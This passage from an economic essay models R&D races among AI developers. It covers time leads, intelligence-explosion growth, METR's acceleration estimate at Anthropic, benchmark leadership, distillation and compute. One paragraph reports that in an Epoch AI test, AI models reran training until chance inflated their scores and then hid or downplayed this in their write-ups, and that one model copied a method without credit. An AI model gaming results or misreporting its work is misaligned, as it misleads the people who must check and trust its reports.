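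When the two approaches are equally fast on average, we can solve Liu's equations for the gap at which the follower quits:

k* = σ/√(2(r + λ)) · arcosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8))/4],

where r is the discount rate, φ is λV/c, which compares the leader's expected winnings per year with its annual costs, and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Suppose the prize is worth 60, research costs 10 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.5 a year, and there is no discounting.

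| Standard deviation of a year's risky progress | Gap at which the follower quits |
|---|---|
| 1 year of steady progress | 1.18 years |
| 0.1 years | About six weeks |
| 0.01 years | About four days |

The critical gap is proportional to σ, so epsilon-preemption returns as σ approaches zero. Without variance, the follower cannot overtake the leader and has no reason to pay for research. In the example, doubling the prize would raise the critical gap from 1.18 to 1.82 years if σ were 1, but the gap would stay at zero if σ were zero.

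If the risky approach is somewhat faster on average, the leader must weigh the extra speed against the danger of losing its lead, which is greatest when the firms are nearly level. When the follower is close to quitting, a lucky result for the leader would drive the follower out, while an unlucky one would probably still leave the leader well ahead. The leader therefore takes the risky approach only when its lead is large. In the example with σ = 1, the risky approach would have to be at least 29% faster on average for the leader to use it in every position.

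The model assumes that the firms' project outcomes are independent. If the leader could copy the follower's risky project and get the same results, the project would not change the gap between them.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, found that players' willingness to take risks does not depend on being able to quit. Players in their model choose how variable their progress is but not its average speed, and they receive a continuous income that rises with their lead, within fixed limits. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. The limits on income help explain this, because they leave a player far behind with little to lose and a player far ahead with little to gain. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players choose risk.

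Making it easier to gamble doesn't always make a follower try harder. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews considers firms with two ways to innovate, one of them a gamble he calls "crazy". Making the crazy method cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large but reduces it when the gap is small. When the method is cheaper, falling far behind matters less to a follower, and moving far ahead is worth less to a leader.

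### Learning that it can be done

In the two-stage race of Dosis and Muthoo, a rival's success puts a firm behind but also proves that the project is feasible. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of success per period and research costing 1, a follower stayed in the race after this news only if the product was worth more than 32.7.

Suppose the product is worth 40. A follower can then expect to make 1.7 after its rival's success. That success can leave it better or worse off, depending on how likely it thought the project was to be feasible. A firm that was already certain of feasibility would have expected to make 7.1 while the two were level, so its rival's success costs it 5.4. But a firm that thought the project only 44% likely to be feasible would have been about to stop, with an expected profit close to zero, so the same success makes it better off. If both firms start out 90%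 confident that the project is feasible, they reach this stopping point after 12 periods without success.

Easier research helps a follower only up to a point. The product value needed to keep it in the race falls from 62.6 when the chance of success is 5% per period to 10.7 when it is 50%, but rises again to 24.2 when it is 90%, because the leader will then probably finish before the follower can draw level. Dosis and Muthoo describe this threshold as always rising with the chance of success, but by their own formula it rises only above about 55%.

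Both firms learn from a success, so each has some reason to let the other pay for the experiments, but only if the product is valuable enough for a follower to compete after its rival succeeds. Dosis and Muthoo mention equilibria in which one firm stops when confidence is low and the other carries on. The firm that stops can return after good news, so it may fall behind partly by choice. This is also more efficient than both firms continuing, because it avoids duplicated research.

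Dosis and Muthoo expect the leader to announce a success quickly if this would make the follower quit, and to hide it if the follower would stay and compete. A follower may therefore be least likely to hear of a success when the news would be most useful to it.

### Learning from a rival's research

A firm may also be able to use its rival's research findings. Economists call this a spillover, and they call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. If that ability depends on doing research, a follower that quits also becomes less able to use its rival's discoveries.

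Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* tests a model by Halmenschlager that adds spillovers to the step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. Whenever both firms do research in the same period, each gains one extra step. Because both gain equally, the spillover shortens the race but does not itself close the gap. The equilibrium therefore follows the same pattern as without spillovers, and a follower two or more steps behind still quits. A spillover that mainly helped the follower, as when one AI developer copies another, would have a different effect.

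In the experiment, a player needed 16 points to win a prize of 20. In each round, players could earn no points for free, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8, before any spillover. A leader that started with two points would need 14 rounds at the slow pace if its rival quit, and would make 17.2. If the rival also kept working at the slow pace, the leader would need only seven rounds and make 18.6. The leader would therefore benefit from a slow follower, but the follower has no reason to pay for a race it will lose.

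Kassab and Xie had 94 participants play ten races each, with a new random pairing for every race. Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a lead of two or four points. In half of the races, players started eight points closer to the target. Both players could see all past choices and the current scores.

Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, but followers often kept trying.

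| Player's position at the start of a round | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Three points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| Two points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Two points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| Three points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| Four points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

In theory, all of these followers should have quit and these leaders should have chosen low effort. Followers came much closer to the prediction when at least five points behind, making no effort in about 94% of rounds. Leaders also spent more than predicted, perhaps because they expected the followers to keep competing. In races that began with a two-point gap, players lost 20% of the profit they could have made together when the target was far away, and 10% when it was closer. The theory predicts no loss in either case.

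Inexperience may be part of the reason, because behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of the sessions. Chasing was also cheap, since a round of high effort cost the equivalent of 20 Canadian cents and the prize was five dollars.

Players made more effort after a round with a spillover. The difference was about 0.8 on a scale from zero to two, after adjusting for the gap between the players. In a separate calculation, it was about 1.0 for followers and 0.5 for leaders. Kassab and Xie conclude that the spillovers encouraged investment. But a spillover occurred only if both players had invested in the previous round, and people who have just invested may be more likely to invest again anyway. Since every race allowed spillovers, the experiment cannot show how much harder they made followers try.

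Doraszelski varied how much the loser of the race could earn by copying the finished invention. As this amount approached the full prize, both firms reduced their effort, and the race became a waiting game in which each firm preferred to let the other pay for the discovery.

### Followers in real industries

Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome as an example of catching up. Celera Genomics entered as the underdog in 1998 and completed a draft in 2000. The Human Genome Project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and working much faster, so the leader's greater knowledge did not lead it to relax.

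More systematic evidence comes from the disk drive industry. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunities, financing constraints, and firms entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants. Lerner suggests that rivalry may matter less in these cases, so the difference supports the idea that followers were responding to competitors.

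Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, compared firms with an estimate of the best technology available. According to Doraszelski's summary, firms that fell behind it tried to catch up. *From Technology Race to Technology Marathon* similarly reports that how far a flat-panel display firm advanced its technology depended largely on how far it had fallen below the industry average, which suggests that firms cared more about keeping up than about finishing first.

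Manufacturers in these industries compete over many generations of products, and a firm that is late with one can still sell it and try again with the next. Leaders may also innovate less because a better product would partly replace the profits from their existing one, as Arrow argued about monopolists. Followers can therefore catch up under these conditions even if epsilon-preemption occurs in a race for a single prize. Studies of active manufacturers are also poorly suited to detecting epsilon-preemption, because firms that never entered due to a rival's head start would not appear in the data.

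## What automated AI research does to a lead

Developers increasingly use AI models to write code, prepare training data and run experiments for the next generation of models, whereas disk drives play little part in designing their successors. If better models do this work better, progress in AI speeds up further progress, and a developer that is slightly ahead gets the benefit slightly earlier than its rivals. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow.

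This feedback could turn a small lead into a large one, but whether the lead grows depends on how one measures it. The feedback would therefore not necessarily make the follower quit.

### Time lead and capability ratio

Let A be a developer's level of capability, measured for example by how much computing power an older method would need to match its best model. A simple model of the feedback loop is

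dA/dt = g · A^(1+b),

where g sets the initial pace and b determines how the pace changes as A rises. The growth rate is g · A^b. If b is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If b is positive, growth speeds up as AI improves. If b is negative, growth slows down, although capability keeps rising.

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is three months ahead. The follower reaches every level three months after the leader did, so the time lead never changes, whatever b is. The ratio of their capabilities is the factor by which the leader's capability grew over the past three months, so it rises and falls with the leader's percentage growth rate.

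The table shows the ratio when g is 0.5 a year and the leader starts at level 1.

| Time since the start | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 years | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| 3.75 years | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.00 |

With b at 0.5, the leader's level is 1/(1 − t/4)² after t years. It reaches 16 after three years and 256 after three and three-quarter years, when the follower is at 64. After four years, the formula gives an infinite level. If T is the time left until that date and L is the time lead, the capability ratio is

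((T + L)/T)^(1/b).

The ratio therefore becomes large only when the time left is about as short as the lead. With three months left, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 4, but a one-day lead gives only 1.02. The ratio for a one-day lead reaches 4 only when one day is left.

No developer can reach infinite capability, so the formula must fail before then. A given set of chips can do only so many calculations, training a model takes time, and methods cannot become more efficient forever. Suppose progress stops at level 256. The leader gets there with four times the follower's capability, but the follower arrives three months later and the ratio falls back to 1. How much the fourfold advantage matters depends on what the leader can do in those three months.

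The ratio also depends on the scale. If we measured capability by the square root of A, a ratio of 4 would become 2. On an index that rises by the same number of points each year, the ratio between two developers' scores shrinks even when b is zero. The time lead is the same on any of these scales.

### What the preemption proof needs

Proposition 1 in the 1983 paper relies on time rather than capability, because the hazard rate can be any rising function of experience. Two AI developers on the same path fit this model if their chance of success rises with their capability. The value of b changes the shape of the hazard rate but not which firm is ahead, even when b is negative and the capability ratio falls towards 1. The proof therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

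This assumes that developers are on the same path. If they can choose their effort, the gap may narrow even when knowledge has increasing returns, as it often did in Doraszelski's race. A rival with less computing power would have a lower g and fall further behind in time, while one that could train its models on the leader's outputs might catch up. Luck could also put another firm ahead, and compounding would then favour that firm.

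A rising capability ratio can still discourage a follower. If a firm's hazard rate is proportional to its capability, the follower has a 47% chance of making the next discovery when the ratio is 1.13, 39% when it is 1.56 and 20% when it is 4. But a follower only a day behind would have nearly even odds until the last few days, and the formula would probably have failed by then. Compounding therefore strengthens the effect of a large lead much more than that of a tiny one.

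Epsilon-preemption also requires a race that is unprofitable if two firms stay in it. Identical compounding does not ensure this, and faster research can even make the race profitable for both. In the earlier example with a prize of 80 and four years of preparation, two firms that stayed to the end each expected to lose about 10, so a slight lead was decisive.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of research for both firms without raising its annual cost of 10. Preparation then takes two years, and the hazard rate afterwards is 1 a year. Each firm expects to spend 25 for an even chance of winning 80, which leaves an expected profit of 15. A firm that starts a day late no longer has a reason to quit. If research at twice the speed also costs twice as much per year, each firm is back to an expected loss of 10, and the late starter quits at once. Preemption therefore depends on the total cost of finishing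 compared with the prize, and acceleration could raise or lower that cost.

### Whether research pays for itself

The value of b depends on how much research effort increases when AI improves, and on how much that increase improves AI further. Davidson, of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures the second part as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software here means the algorithms and data that determine how much capability a developer gets from its chips.

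Call the answer r. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as good. Let A now stand for the level of software, with a fixed stock of chips, and suppose that research effort is proportional to A^α. If I is the total research done so far, A is proportional to I^r and I grows in proportion to A^α. Combining the two gives the earlier formula, with

b = α − 1/r.

| How research effort responds to better AI | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
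|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (α = 1) | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 |
| As the square root (α = 0.5) | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.25 |
| Not at all (α = 0) | b = −1 | b = −0.5 | b = −0.25 |

In the top row, software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles. Progress then accelerates by itself if r is above 1. If effort rises only with the square root of A, r must be above 2 for this to happen. If better AI does not increase research effort, progress does not accelerate by itself at any value of r.

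Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that full automation could start a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. A three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress at the recent pace if progress were three times as fast, and two and a half years if it were ten times as fast.

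The main counterargument is that ideas get harder to find. If r is 1 and effort stays constant, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before. Developers have so far offset this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Because the number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate, AI would have to contribute more and more to keep progress at its new speed.

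The available data can't settle the question. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Developers added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past records how much each contributed. The value of r may also change, so even a good estimate from the past decade might not hold after automation.

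### Computing power and experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a developer suddenly had ten times as much research labour but no more chips, the extra researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Economists often model such limits with a formula like

E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where E is effective research effort, L is labour, C is computing power, and a lower ρ means that labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. The table shows how much effort rises when only labour increases.

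| Substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| ρ = −1/3 | 2.5 times | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| ρ = −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| No substitution | No change | No change | No change |

The first two rows look similar when labour has risen tenfold, but only the second has a ceiling. An early speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how large the speed-up can become. If there is a ceiling, α falls towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful, and b eventually turns negative. The capability ratio between two developers on the same path could then grow for a while and later shrink, even if the time lead stays the same.

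Eth and Davidson reply that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more and more experiments, and training could take less time. Their argument is weaker if some algorithms work only at a large scale. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that progress might then be much slower without larger training runs.

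Research labour may also have internal bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each result needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as many results. A commenter made this point about a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents the model as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. If a developer's code output more than doubles, either the other work is a less strict bottleneck than assumed or some of the extra code is of little use, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.

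### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked for just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

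METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

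METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The company said this information could accelerate other developers. The published evidence also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the tests.

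Frequent model releases can also create a false impression of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes one correction, which draws a line between successive record-setting models instead of treating each record as a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation much less plausible.

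Even a lasting doubling of speed would not show that b is positive, because g could have doubled once while b was zero, for example if developers had found a better way to train models. To show that b is positive, we would need to see the growth rate keep rising as capability rises, and one year of data is not enough for that.

### How much extra labour a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that if the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

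Cotra assumes that software is improving two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and substitute for each other as in the first row of the table above. Effort then rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied research labour by four to nine. She raises this estimate to about ten to account for the ideas already used up.

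Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, which is close, but people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumed substitution parameter, ρ. If ρ is −1/3, tripling the speed of research would take about 17 times the labour, and if ρ is −1, no amount of labour would be enough.

This is why Davidson thinks METR's result counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson said that some economists hold this view. He finds it more plausible that compute will become a limit later, once progress reaches several times today's pace, and the doubling does not test that possibility.

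Davidson draws a stronger conclusion about the first part of the loop. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and he had not expected that rise to produce so much additional research labour. In the notation above, this suggests a higher α. If AI did not cause the acceleration, research effort may now yield more progress than before, which would mean a higher r, or hiring or experiment compute may have grown faster. Davidson considers the result evidence for an intelligence explosion but is still unsure whether one will happen.

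The result surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

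If a rival were three months behind Anthropic on the same path, a doubled pace would make that lead worth six months of progress at the old rate, or between four and nine months across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. But that range covers only Anthropic. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This could mean that rivals are accelerating less, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The data therefore do not show whether Anthropic's time lead or its capability ratio has changed.

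### What AI can do without human researchers

In the compounding model, AI performs the research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of how close that is. Epoch AI asked two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop.

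Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. Its version also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

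Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. People would therefore have to check such work carefully, so it would save less labour.

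Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper. Implementing an idea therefore seems to be an obstacle, as well as coming up with it. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

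*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It also cautions that the benchmarks where agents are now making progress cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

These findings are compatible with METR's, because AI can make researchers much faster by taking over coding and other well-defined tasks while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". For now, how much a leading developer benefits from better models depends on how much of the models' work its staff can direct and check.

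## Whether AI developers can see, copy and overtake one another

The preemption proof assumes that each firm can see immediately whether its rival is still working, that the firm with more experience stays ahead, and that the follower cannot copy the leader. Data on AI models released in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of these assumptions.

### What rivals can see

Rivals would almost certainly notice if a leading developer left the race, because the large developers release new models every few months and constantly advertise for staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Proposition 1 in the 1983 paper requires little more than knowing whether a rival is still in the race, because its firms can only work or not work. If firms can also vary their speed, a developer needs to know how fast its rivals are moving, which is harder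 to find out.

Outsiders judge progress mostly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark results into one scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so models that a developer keeps to itself are usually missing. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

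Even a released model may not show everything its developer has. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 uses the same base model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. If a request triggers a filter for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or model copying, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 8% of tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.

Rivals know even less about each other's methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its research that METR had found most informative. In Kim and Poggi's model, firms have good reason to hide a faster method when the prize is large.

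### Who has led

Combining Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 with its later announcements gives the following leaders on the ECI.

| Took the lead | Developer | Model | Time until another developer led |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 days |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 days |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
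| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 days |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | About three months |
| By mid-September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | About two months |
| By mid-November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | |

The lead passed from one developer to another at least seven times in just over two years, but OpenAI held it for 596 of the first 635 days. Google took the lead twice, and each time OpenAI regained it within little more than three weeks.

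Some of these changes are too small to be sure of. Epoch AI counts any rise in its central estimate as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In its July analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, but in its September data, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8. Neither model had changed, but Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds new benchmarks and models.

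The margin between the leading models was wider in the autumn. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend line, which rises 14 points a year, would have reached that score in about April 2027. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI.

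Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on its Intelligence Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) lists Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model had scored 50, eight points behind the leader. Google narrowed the gap to five points even though the top score rose by seven.

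The leader on this index also changed during the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the lead in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was narrowly first in July, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in September. Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times, so we can compare rankings across months but not scores.

The order also depends on the measure used. When GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, and software engineering may matter more for automating AI research. Five developers each had a model that came first in at least one of the nine tests in the October version of the Intelligence Index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, although they judged it weak at software engineering.

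Developers can also raise a model's score by using more computation per question. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That difference is far larger than the gaps between the leading developers.

A small lead at the public frontier has therefore not kept a developer in front. This fits poorly with Proposition 1, where the order never changes.

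### Public rank and research position

A developer can top a public ranking without having the best model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead. o3 scored higher when it came out, so Google may never have been ahead in research, although OpenAI could have improved o3 after announcing it.

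Something similar may have happened in 2026. Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations were already using the model by then. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's research may have drawn level with OpenAI's well before the public ranking changed.

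A developer's true time lead is its lead in release dates, plus the time it held back its own model, minus the time its rival held back its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro about seven weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5. If Anthropic had held back its model ten weeks longer than OpenAI did, Anthropic would have been three weeks ahead. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can't be sure who leads when the release dates are only a few weeks apart.

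The delays also roughly indicate the observation lag between developers. In these two cases, a comparable public release came about six weeks to four months after a model was announced. The observation lag could be longer, since developers use models internally before announcing them. It could also be shorter, because rivals learn a good deal from the announcement itself. For example, OpenAI's rivals knew in December 2024 that o3 existed, even though they could not use it.

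This lag is about as long as a typical lead. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, eleven models set a new record on the ECI. Another developer took between 16 and 216 days to release a model that scored at least as high, with a median of 103 days, or about 15 weeks. Counting near misses could shorten some of these intervals. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, but o3's interval is 216 days because no rival matched its score before Gemini 3 Pro.

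In the 1983 step race, a follower competes only if the time lead is no longer than the observation lag. A typical lead in AI is close to that limit, and a rival a month or two behind might well catch up before the leader noticed. The leader would probably notice a rival catching up by building a huge new data centre, but not one catching up by finding a better way to train its models.

### How followers copy

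A follower does not have to discover everything again by itself. One short cut is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and discards any that fail its checks. It then adjusts its own model to make

−Σ log p(y | x)

as small as possible, where y is the stronger model's answer to question x, p(y | x) is the probability that the follower's model would give the same answer, and the sum covers all the answers it kept. The follower's model thereby learns to imitate good answers without repeating the trial and error that first produced them.

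A follower can only distill a model it has access to. If the leader releases a model three months after finishing it, and the follower needs two months to collect answers and train on them, the copy will be finished at least five months after the original. To overtake the leader, the follower has to add something of its own.

The leader can also make copying harder. Anthropic's filters send requests that look like distillation attempts to an older model, so a follower that triggers them learns from weaker answers. Rules against such copying would have to distinguish it from ordinary research. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes an industry letter that urges policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of a model.

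Developers can't apply such filters to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A follower can adapt an open-weight model instead of starting from nothing. It can also distil from the probabilities the model gives to every possible next word, which contain more information than the finished answer.

Followers can also learn from published research, but Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's research test suggests that reading about a method may not be enough.

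People take much of the missing know-how with them when they leave a company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has since overtaken OpenAI on both indexes. Other former OpenAI employees started Thinking Machines in early 2025. By July 2026, its best model was at about the level GPT-5 had reached eleven months earlier.

Meta rebuilt its AI research group in the summer of 2025, partly by hiring from rivals. According to Epoch's data, Meta's best new model was nearly seven months behind the frontier in April 2025 and less than five months behind a year later. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so we can't credit the whole improvement to its new staff.

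### How far behind the followers are

The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months on the general index since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the British government's estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones.

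| What the open-weight models did | How far they were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
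| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Four months is probably too low as a general figure. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. Epoch acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would explain why these models do worse when the questions are secret.

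The Intelligence Index changed in the same direction. Its October version relies mainly on tests with secret questions or answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

Chinese developers lag the frontier by about as much as open-weight models do, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

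State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concludes instead that the gap in performance has effectively closed. The July ranking by Artificial Analysis fits that view, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 and the leader 61, but the 12-point gap in October does not. A narrow gap on one index can therefore come from tests too easy to separate the best models.

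In the data, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly overtake one another, at least in public. Chinese developers have kept pace with the frontier for more than three years without once reaching it. That is what we would expect if followers relied mainly on copying, but a shortage of computing power could also explain it.

### Chips

A follower may know what to do and still lack the chips to do it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also find that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years.

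Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so computing power alone does not determine a developer's position. Copying and more efficient methods may each make up part of the difference. The national totals also leave out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad and include chips not used to train new models.

China's computing power is also less concentrated. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. This makes it harder to train a very large model in one place.

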